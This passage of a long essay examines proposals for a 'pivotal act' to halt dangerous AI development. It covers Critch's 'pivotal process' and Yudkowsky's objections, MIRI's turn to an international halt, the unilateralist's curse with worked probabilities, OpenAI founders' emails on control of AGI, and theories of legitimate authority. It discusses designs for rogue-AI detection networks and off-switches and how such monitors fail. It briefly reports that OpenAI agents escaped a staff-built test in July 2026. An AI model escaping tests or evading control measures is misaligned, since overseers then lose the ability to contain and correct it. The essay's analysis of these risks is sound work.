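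The same distinction applies to a series of bounded tasks. In the earlier example of a ten-year halt on training, a company could have its AI map the data centres and design the chip meter and the off-switch, then let others decide whether anyone should use the switch. The company might have to do the engineering because its technology is ahead of everyone else's, but that is not a reason for it to make the decision as well.

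Critch's June 2022 proposal of a pivotal process builds on this. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but concludes that people should not encourage any single actor to try to change the world's course, because that actor would need so much power. His example, which he calls the "AI immune system", is the secure internet and network of pulse devices described earlier. He thinks this route is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because it alarms fewer people and no company has to hire staff willing to break into other firms. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that it will succeed.

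### Whether the distributed version is any milder

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said Critch's plan seemed to need a global dictatorship, and asked whether drones would kill the leaders who opposed it. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary such plans are.

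Another commenter, an engineer who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, pointed out that a network for detecting rogue AI has to read internet traffic, which attackers can write. The engineer proposed having many separate machines inspect the traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no connection to the wider internet, where people would review each alert before anything fired. Even this design might send the response to the wrong place. The engineer also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour, and compared a pulse device to a missile, because firing one from the United States at a suspected AI in Russia could start a war.

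Another commenter thought that any detector would have a serious weakness. If it were too sensitive, it would shut down innocent people's computers, and if it were not sensitive enough, it would miss the AI it was built to find. If its builders keep updating it, an attacker may be able to corrupt the updates. If they never update it, they must solve a very hard problem perfectly at the start.

These are strong objections to the immune system as Critch described it, though he had said that it needed much more detail. But most of them apply at least as strongly to a group that acts alone. A company that burned every GPU would also have to find the chips, overcome resistance in every country, and keep watch afterwards so that nobody made more. The outcome requires monitoring and force whoever brings it about, but if several states share the work, more people can refuse to take part or point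 out a mistake. Yudkowsky showed that Critch's plan was not gentle, but this is not a reason for one group to carry out a harsh plan alone.

A reply that is harder for Critch to answer came from a commenter on his April essay, who wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter argued that people who talk about pivotal acts usually picture a world in which they are worried and most organisations are not, so it doesn't help to tell them that the United Nations should deal with the problem. In the commenter's view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about whether evidence will move global institutions, but they have not made a logical error. The commenter still agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one group is harmful.

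Critch particularly liked another commenter's suggestion that plans differ in how much technical and how much political ability they need. The extremes are a person who could build an aligned AI of almost unlimited power in a basement, without political support, and a person who already ruled the world and had no need of AI. Every realistic plan falls between them, so a group with weaker technology needs more allies.

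Bensinger, who had earlier explained MIRI's strategy, wrote the longest defence of pivotal acts. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful, because humanity might turn out to need one. He worried that plans with many steps and participants would hide their flaws and slow down the most careful projects. He also thought Critch used "safer" ambiguously. When American regulators delayed COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, he wrote, they reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but far more people came to harm because there were no tests. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for permission may do less harm itself and still leave the world in more danger.

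One of Bensinger's opponents thought they really disagreed about how suddenly AI will change the world and how likely disaster is if nothing changes. A person who thinks disaster is almost certain will accept a gamble that a slightly more hopeful person would reject. Bensinger disputed this, saying he saw a pivotal act as a specific key for a specific lock, not a gamble. He thought that if the future is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process will have saved it. His opponent gave almost the same odds to pivotal acts that people plan as such.

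Some participants thought the group's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk its operators out of acting alone if that were a mistake. A task-limited AI offers much less protection, because it would give its opinion only if the group asked it to compare the options, and a group that had already made up its mind might not ask.

### What the disagreement turns on

A rough calculation shows what a supporter of acting alone has to believe. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody stops the other projects, and *g* the chance that institutions stop them in time. Let *f* be the chance that a group acting alone causes a catastrophe, whether because the AI goes wrong, other countries retaliate or the group abuses its power. If the group acts alone at once, the risk of catastrophe is *f*. If everyone relies on institutions, it is (1 − *g*)*d*. If the group tries institutions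 first and acts alone only when they fail, it is (1 − *g*)*f*.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *g* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.5. These numbers are only illustrations. The last column covers the possibility that waiting makes acting alone more dangerous, for example because rivals catch up:

| Plan | Risk if waiting does no harm | Risk if waiting raises *f* to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
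| Rely on institutions only | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Try institutions first, then act alone | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Pessimism about governments justifies acting at once only if delay is harmful. If waiting does no harm, it is better to try institutions first, even if they have only a 1 per cent chance of success. The argument for acting immediately therefore depends heavily on Bensinger's point about slowing down careful projects. A group in this position would also have trouble knowing when institutions had failed, since governments rarely rule out acting later.

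*f* is just as important. If it is 0.9, relying on institutions is the better choice even when *g* is only 0.05, because the risk is then 0.855. *f* is also the number that outsiders are least able to check. The group would be estimating the reliability of its own AI and the quality of its own judgement, and would have strong reasons to think well of both.

The argument depends mainly on whether institutions can act soon enough and whether the group can be confident in its own attempt. Critch and Yudkowsky largely agree about the danger.

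### How MIRI's position changed

MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on a project with a safe, limited AGI to end the period of danger. In 2023 MIRI adopted new objectives, including making it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The halt would last until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems everywhere.

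An April 2024 newsletter explains that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments. In terms of the calculation, its estimate of *f* had risen, so a treaty could be the better bet even if *g* remained low. MIRI did not claim that governments were likely to succeed. In *The Problem*, MIRI researchers write that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not halt development.

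MIRI's governance team has since published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The four include a light-touch approach with little government intervention, a national project in which the United States would build advanced AI and try to control it, and "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries would develop the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it. The team judged the halt to be the only one without unacceptable risks. They rejected the national project because of dangers that include misalignment and war, so they did not consider unilateral control safe even when a government held it.

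The team then described what a halt could involve. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed restrictions on research and an international body to monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs. He drew on earlier arms control agreements and acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the proposal into a detailed agreement. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the sample treaty was meant to show that a global halt is possible.

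The treaty is close to the one exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, a worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. His objection to the AI immune system also applies to the treaty, because it requires worldwide monitoring and some way to deal with countries that refuse. Yudkowsky accepts these requirements, and has argued that governments should track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The treaty at least specifies who would do the monitoring and what the rules would be, so critics can examine the coercion in advance, which they couldn't do with Critch's sketch.

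MIRI now favours something like Critch's pivotal process, but not because it accepted his objection. The reasons it gave in 2024 were about what was likely to work, not whether a private group had any right to act for everyone. If researchers unexpectedly solved alignment while governments did nothing, those reasons would be much weaker, and the old argument for acting alone could become attractive again.

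### Whether the events of 2026 change the argument

In 2022 the claim that institutions would not act was mostly a prediction about how people would respond to evidence that did not yet exist. Some of that evidence now exists, most strikingly the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for "tools" to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are.

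This fits Critch's expectation that surprising capabilities would change people's minds before AGI arrived. The process was less orderly than he described, since the most alarming evidence came from an accident and not from a company's demonstration to neutral experts. Many of the people whose minds changed already worked in the industry. This still poses a problem for the argument that AI companies must act alone, because several of the people who could do so are asking for someone else to take charge.

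The warnings also support part of the original argument. Executives who say they can't slow down alone are describing the race that Yudkowsky worried about, in which no developer can make the world safe by stopping alone. They have shown that they want outside restraint, but they may not get it. By early October 2026 no treaty like MIRI's was in force. MIRI has collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, going back to 2017, as evidence that China is willing to engage on AI governance, but making such statements is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

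One of the 2022 commenters had remarked that a sudden shock does not make politicians smarter but can change their priorities, and that people who have prepared can then get things done quickly. Critch's hope depends on preparation like this, for example a draft treaty. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that, even in the best case, there would be between three months and two years in which only a few actors had AGI. Governments that waited for that period to begin would have very little time to negotiate an agreement and even less to start inspections.

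The July incident also lowers the estimate of how safely a group could act alone. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to be in that position, and its agents got out of a test that its own staff had set up. A decisive sequence would require far more capable systems to stay within their limits while doing something much more dangerous, and the company would have only one chance to get it right.

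## What planning to act alone does before anyone acts

An AI company that plans to shut down its rivals may never carry out the plan, because another company may pull ahead, a treaty may make the plan unnecessary, or the AI may never become capable enough. The plan can still do harm, because people respond to what they expect others to do. A firm that learns a competitor intends to wipe its computers will change its security, hiring and schedule long before the competitor acts. Critch devoted much of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* to harms of this kind. They don't depend on whether the argument for acting alone is sound, so someone could accept that argument and still think no company should adopt acting alone as a policy.

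### Inside the organisation

Critch argues that a company planning to act alone needs staff who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He predicts that they will distrust other institutions, and that those institutions will stop wanting to work with them. His prediction depends on many of the staff knowing the plan, and on their willingness to break into a competitor's systems carrying over into ordinary dealings with regulators and suppliers. He offers no data on either point. Armies are a possible counterexample, since they recruit people who are ready to use force and their officers work with civilians every day, but they have a legal mandate that an AI company would lack. A directing group could keep a friendly staff by dividing the work into bounded tasks so that few people knew the plan, but it would then lose most of its veto points.

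Critch expects distrust inside the company to worsen as the company grows. The first members know one another, but later recruits bring other opinions, and colleagues may take ordinary dissent as a sign that someone will betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he adds that the chief executive would also have to worry about developers who are willing to violate property and borders for the greater good. They may have their own idea of what that good is, and one of them could slip out with a thumb drive and try to use the AI against the company.

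OpenAI's history shows that a leading laboratory can suffer severe distrust without any known plan to act alone. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified in October 2025 that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent board members, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Showing that a plan to act alone makes such distrust worse would require comparing laboratories that have one with similar laboratories that don't. In 2022 Critch knew of no successful laboratory that seemed to have one, so the comparison could not be made.

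His third prediction is that a group that obtains a powerful technology will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the group down. This is plausible if its lead is short and its staff joined in order to act. The closest historical case is the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, he changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project.

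Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb. He had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. The German threat had persuaded him to start work on the bomb, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. The war with Japan gave the American government another reason to continue, so the case doesn't show how much the pressure that Critch describes contributed.

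### Among rivals

Critch predicts that planning to act alone will affect other companies in two ways. First, they will race harder. If the winner intends to shut everyone else down, the losers will have no say over the future and no chance to apply their own ideas about safety, so each company will take more risks to avoid losing. Second, they will become afraid. Staff who change jobs will tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors may fear for their physical safety as well as their property, since an attempt to destroy their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. He thinks frightened laboratories may then hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own.

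A plan to act alone could start a race that makes AI development less safe, but only if rivals learned of the plan, believed it could succeed, and saw speed as their best response. A firm that expects a burglary normally calls the police, and a rival would likewise race only if it thought the authorities could not help. Racing would probably make the work less safe, but not certainly, because a company can speed up by buying more chips and hiring more people without cutting its tests.

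### The founders of OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

A lawsuit between OpenAI's founders has made some of their private reasoning public. Elon Musk, who helped found the company in 2015, accuses his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. The primary filing is the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which Musk, his former OpenAI liaison Shivon Zilis and his company xAI submitted to a federal court in California on 14 November 2024. It cites an email thread of 20 September 2017 as Exhibit 13. Its account of that day quotes Musk's angry reply and a reassuring one from Altman, but not the message that prompted them.

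OpenAI (2024) published the thread containing that message a month later, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. One sentence differs by a few words from the court exhibit, but this does not affect the passage about control.

The founders had been negotiating over a new for-profit company. A week earlier, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He expected that once the board grew to 16 members, his side would have seven votes and he would have about a quarter of the influence.

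Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him, and they expected him to keep it as the company neared AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it unwise to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying.

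The thread shows that people at the centre of the field feared a rival's sole control of AGI and then feared the same thing from a partner. It contains no proposal to shut down other laboratories, so it is not a direct test of Critch's claim. But the position Musk would hold alarmed Sutskever and Brockman years before there was any AGI to control, which supports Critch's view that people react strongly to the possibility of domination. Musk had already said he did not intend to dominate, and they did not believe him. This suggests that a company could give up any plan to act alone and still frighten its rivals.

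There were other motives besides fear. In the same email, the two men admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years ahead. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Zilis wrote two days later that Altman admitted having lost a lot of trust with both of them. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that Musk also wanted to be chief executive, so there was an ordinary contest for a job as well as an argument about AGI.

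Both parties also chose what to publish, and some of the emails are partly blacked out. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described its founders as refusing to give in to Musk's demands for control, while the complaint describes Altman and Brockman as wanting to turn a charity into a business. The trial did not settle which account is right, because the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 for being filed too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

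### Whether fear of a rival changed the pace

Fear of Google contributed more to OpenAI's founding than to the later quarrel. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world.

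The fear also affected the pace. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to work with a high sense of urgency and produce something significant within six to nine months, because he thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. The same month he complained of "extreme mental stress" over DeepMind, which he accused of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and offered to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI as a possible reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path in which the nonprofit would become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

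These messages date from the time of the decisions, so they are better evidence than later recollections. But Musk was also trying to win support for his own plans, which soon included moving OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and firms also race competitors for money. The emails show founders who wanted more computing power and staff, faster, but they don't show anyone dropping a safety check out of fear. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety and was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same message he proposed growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. The emails are good evidence for Critch's prediction about racing but don't test his prediction about safety.

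### The most optimistic group decides

Fear of one laboratory helped to create another, and each additional group that is ready to act on its own judgement adds a risk, even if all of them mean well. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to decisions made for the common good and call the problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody, the group with the highest opinion of that step will take it, and that group is likely to have overestimated its value.

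In their model, a step has a true value *V*, which is positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Each group sees only an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group wrongly acts if its error is greater than 1, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(1), or about 16 per cent, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. Five independent groups all hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so there is about a 58 per cent chance that at least one acts, although each is right 84 per cent of the time. With *N* groups, the probability that at least one takes a harmful step is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

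| True value of the step | 1 group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |

A very harmful step is much less likely to go ahead, but the chance that at least one of ten groups takes it is still about nine times the chance that a single group does. The curse therefore makes the fear that Critch describes more dangerous. If one company's plan frightens four others into making their own, the chance that somebody takes a step of value −1 rises from 16 to 58 per cent, even if none of the five judges worse than before.

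The model assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five made exactly the same error, the risk would stay at 16 per cent, so the true figure lies between 16 and 58 per cent. The model also assumes that nobody is biased, but a company that has spent years preparing to act may well overrate its plan. If each group overrates a step of value −1 by half a unit, the risks are those in the row for −0.5, and at least one of five groups would go ahead 84 per cent of the time.

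### Remedies, and the cost of waiting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the excess of action or obstruction disappears. The most obvious of the several methods they suggest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning. This may fail because the information is dangerous, because the groups can't identify one another, or because they still disagree afterwards. An AI company that shared this information would also be showing its competitors what it could do.

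A group can instead correct its own judgement by asking what the step is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest of all, and acting only if the answer is still positive. In one version of the model, where a step is equally likely in advance to be good or bad, each group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. With four groups, this cuts the chance that someone takes a step of value −1 from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, while a step of value +1 still goes ahead about 94 per cent of the time.

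The last approach is to keep one's own opinion but defer to others on whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, but it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. Deferring to the law is more practical, but national laws can leave the same problem between countries, since the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid. A majority vote does much better. If five independent groups voted on a step of value −1, a majority would wrongly approve it only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with a 58 per cent chance that at least one group would take the step if each could act alone.

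Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among the capable groups is tilted towards those who favoured the step from the start, because some groups that thought it was a bad idea will never have developed the capability. Millions of people who would live with the result may also have no vote. Even so, groups have managed to pause risky work together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

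Waiting for agreement is also harmful when inaction is dangerous. A veto creates the reverse of the curse, because one group's mistake can block a good step. If a step of value +1 needs the consent of all five groups, each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, and there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as a real example, because any of its five permanent members can stop a resolution alone. Requiring everyone to agree would therefore be as poor a rule as letting anyone act.

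History also seems to support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks often brought about what people now regard as progress, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra boldness did them good. Ellsberg is also a poor model for a pivotal act. He gave the public information and let them decide what to do about it, whereas a company that disabled everyone else's AI would decide for them.

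The danger of inaction changes the calculation, since a step is worth more if the alternative is catastrophe. Someone already nearly sure that the step is better than doing nothing can reasonably act on a lower estimate than the model's 0.54 or 1. But urgency is a poor reason to skip the correction, because a group can raise its threshold, or imagine how the other capable groups would vote, without contacting anyone or losing a day. The imagined vote is only as accurate as the group's knowledge of the others, and people tend to overestimate how much others agree with them.

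### Secret and conditional plans

A defender of acting alone might answer that most of these harms arise because other people know about the plan, so the company should keep it secret. Secrecy would work against rivals for as long as it held. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people know and each independently has a 3 per cent chance per year of revealing the plan. It then has about a 99 per cent chance of coming out within five years. With five people and a 1 per cent chance each, that falls to about 22 per cent. This suggests that a plan can stay secret only if very few people know about it.

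Even a small group can't be sure of secrecy. OpenAI's founders emailed one another privately in 2017, and seven years later the emails were public. Musk's lawsuit also exposed Brockman's private diary, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes how Musk's lawyers quoted it. A court can order a company to release its files even if the company forbids its staff to talk.

Secrecy also does nothing to relieve the pressure to act quickly, and may increase it, because the few who know the plan have chosen one another and hear no objections. It makes the unilateralist's curse harder to correct, too. A group needs some idea of how many others might act before it can set its own threshold, and if every group hides its plan, each will underestimate that number. Rivals can still draw conclusions from what they see. Sutskever and Brockman judged Musk by the terms he wanted and the way he negotiated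 for them, without seeing any secret document.

A strictly conditional plan is easier to defend. A company might resolve to stop a rival by force only if the rival is about to release an AI that would kill everyone and governments have refused to act. Supporters could fairly say that a responsible rival has nothing to fear. This is a good answer if everyone can see when the condition is met, for example because the rival's AI has already begun attacking people. But a plan to prevent extinction would probably have to take effect before any attack, so it would depend on the company's own forecast of what the rival's AI would do.

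The curse then returns in a slightly different form. If a rival's system is safe, but five companies each judge it separately with some error, the most alarmed of the five decides whether to attack. The rival also has a reason to hide its safety problems, since they could persuade another company that the condition for attacking had been met. There is no direct evidence of how a laboratory would respond to such a threat, but it would probably stop publishing its failures.

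Even if the company plans to act only under certain conditions, it has to develop the means of attack, find the targets and recruit the people before it knows whether it will need them. Outsiders who notice these preparations can't tell whether the plan is conditional. Musk's partners at OpenAI likewise would not rely on his assurance that his control of the company would soon shrink. A company could answer most of these objections by letting an outside body judge whether its conditions had been met, but it would then no longer be planning to act alone.

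## What would make the group's power legitimate

A company could let an outside body judge whether it may act, but the body's approval gives the company the right to act only if the body had the authority to grant it. If a trade association or a parliament approved a plan to switch off foreign data centres, a laboratory on another continent could fairly ask what gave that body the authority to decide. Political philosophers have long disagreed about the answer. Most of them were writing about states, so their theories need some adapting to apply to a few people with a very capable AI.

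### Good results, acceptance and right

Suppose the group in the earlier example carries out all six steps. The world's AI chips contain its meters, it uses the off-switch against three companies that ignore the ten-year halt, and by the end researchers know how to align powerful AI. That result is good, but it does not establish that people accept the group's power or that the group had a right to it. Those are also separate questions, because people might be grateful to a group that had no right to act, or resent one that did.

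Many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean only acceptance. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced this belief to tradition, faith in particular rulers or trust in the law, and thought it made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could. A directing group would need this kind of acceptance, because its meters are useless unless factory workers, customs officers and inspectors cooperate.

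Acceptance still doesn't give anyone a right to rule. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) points out that people have often felt obligations towards rulers who merely held irresistible power over them. If belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination, and a group with the world's best AI could presumably indoctrinate people more efficiently than any state has. Simmons adds that a legitimate government can lose support because its citizens are deceived, or overwhelmed by a war. An opinion poll therefore can't establish whether the group's power is legitimate.

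Simmons's main argument is that good results don't give anyone a right to rule. Justifying an arrangement means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives. Legitimacy, as he uses the word, is a particular ruler's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. He compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable, and may make the world better, but it has no right to sign you up against your will and bill you.

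Most arguments for a pivotal act are arguments for halting dangerous AI projects. Even if such an argument succeeds, it shows only that somebody should stop those projects, not that this group may do it or that a researcher in Seoul has a duty to obey.

### Consent

John Locke wrote in 1690 that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". Simmons defends a version of this view in which consent must be free and informed, and binds only the people who give it. A state can therefore have rights over people who agreed to its rule but not over neighbours who did not.

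On this account the directing group has very few rights. A chip buyer who signs a contract that mentions the meter has agreed to the meter, but not to an off-switch that the contract leaves out. If no other chips are on sale, it is doubtful whether the buyer agreed freely. A laboratory that never bought a metered chip has not agreed to anything.

This is a problem for any halt, because a single refusal can defeat it. Simmons accepts that result, arguing that if an institution can survive only by forcing unwilling people to take part, it has no right to force them. But he has in mind people who do no harm by staying out. He also recognises a duty not to harm others, and a laboratory whose next system may well kill its neighbours is doing more than declining to join. On this view anyone might be entitled to stop that one system, as anyone may stop a man from setting fire to a street, but stopping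 it would not give them a right to govern for ten years.

A better argument for the group comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who live without a common law make one another insecure just by living that way, so each has a duty to accept law. By the same reasoning, every racing laboratory would have a duty to accept common rules. Simmons objects that a duty to join some lawful order is not a duty to obey whichever order claims you. Even if every laboratory had a duty to join a halt, it might not have a duty to join the one this group runs.

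A defender of the group could cite David Hume's objection to Locke, that almost all states began in violence and without their subjects' consent, and argue that if such a beginning doesn't disqualify France, it shouldn't disqualify the group. Simmons can reply that a lack of consent counts against existing states too. Anyone who still thinks France is legitimate has to base its authority on something other than consent, and then ask whether the group could meet the same test.

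### Better judgement

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by using your own judgement. A captain who wants to reach harbour does well to obey a pilot who knows the rocks. The pilot's instruction then replaces the captain's own weighing of the risks, rather than being one more thing to weigh.

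The head of a laboratory already has an overwhelming reason not to release a system that kills everyone. If the directing group could predict such disasters much more reliably than she can, she should stop a training run when it tells her to. But the group has this authority only on questions where it knows better than she does. Its AI may be very good at identifying dangerous systems, but that gives the group no special insight into how much medical progress people should give up for a safer decade, or who should do research in the meantime.

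The group would also have to issue instructions. An off-switch takes away the laboratory head's choice without giving her an instruction to follow, so a group that relies on it alone is using force rather than exercising authority in Raz's sense.

She would also need to know whom to obey. Placani (2021) argues that Raz's account requires that people can tell when an authority is legitimate, and gives reasons to doubt that they can. The group could publish its past predictions, but a good record with ordinary systems might be little evidence of how well it could predict a radically new one. Critics including the philosopher David Estlund make the more basic objection that knowing more than other people doesn't make you their boss. Raz has answered that this shows only that knowledge is not enough for political authority, though it may still be necessary.

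### Rules that everyone could accept

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as reasonable and rational, can endorse". The test is whether citizens could agree to those essentials for reasons they share despite their different religions and moral views, whether or not they have actually agreed. Rawls thought legitimacy required less than justice, so an institution can pass the test and still be unjust.

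The sixth step in the example fails because the group decides when to use the switch, and against whom, without any rules. If it adopted the rule "nobody may train an AI above this size", a doctor in Brazil and an engineer in China could both accept it for the sake of their own safety. They would have much more trouble accepting "nobody except us may". A group that exempted its own laboratory, perhaps because it needed AI to run the halt, would have to defend the exemption in terms that outsiders could accept. It might, for example, let inspectors from other countries supervise the laboratory.

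Even the first rule might not satisfy everyone. A person dying of a disease that a larger AI might help to cure has an understandable reason to reject the rule. Rawls's followers must then either call her unreasonable or admit that very few rules pass their test. Some of them require agreement only on a procedure for making the decision.

### Fair procedures, results and domination

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases legitimacy on procedure. He argues that people will always disagree deeply about what to do and have no shared standard for settling it, so only a fair way of deciding can make a decision binding on those who lose. He also argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Estlund objects that a coin toss is fair too, but democrats can reply that it gives nobody a say.

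On this account, voters would need a say in the purpose of the sequence before the group set the first task. A vote on the sixth step alone would come too late, because the meters would already be in place and nobody would have asked the AI to look for another solution, so voters could only choose between using the switch and leaving it unused.

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), the philosopher Richard Arneson denies that procedure matters in this way. He argues that a society should have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles. An undemocratic regime could therefore be the right one even if its results were miserable, provided that every available alternative were worse. He gives the example of Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could use its votes to subordinate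 Catholics even though every Catholic had a vote. He also imagines a sole ruler who uses their power to keep everyone else equal.

A directing group would most like to cite Arneson's theory, but his test is harder to pass than it looks. It judges how a system would operate, so the group can't justify its power only by stopping a dangerous AI. The group has to compare ten years of its own rule, including the chance that its members become greedy or that somebody steals control from them, with ten years under a treaty or some other arrangement. Arneson says that people who share his approach can still conclude that democracy does best in a wide range of modern settings.

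One argument for that conclusion is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If 1,001 citizens are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But if each citizen is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority will almost always be wrong. On a strange technical question, such as whether an AI is deceiving its makers, members of the public might well be right less than half the time. People who follow the same news will also tend to make the same mistakes.

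The republican philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. By this definition, a group that can switch off a metered chip dominates the chip's owner from the day the chip arrives. The group's good character doesn't change this, because the owner still depends on the group staying good. For Pettit, power stops dominating people when they share control of it equally. His view doesn't justify leaving AI companies alone, though, because a company that could release a catastrophic system whenever it chose would already dominate everyone else.

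### Four groups with the same switch

The table applies each account to four hypothetical groups that carry out the same sequence. The first is a group of benevolent experts who act in secret and succeed. The second is an elected government that directs the sequence against the rest of the world. The third is a company that one country's legislature has authorised. The fourth is a group that acts because it believes the danger is too close for any authority to decide in time. The philosophers themselves did not discuss these cases.

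| Source of the right | Secret experts | Elected government | Authorised company | Emergency group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | Over people who agreed | Over people who agreed | To stop an immediate danger, not to rule |
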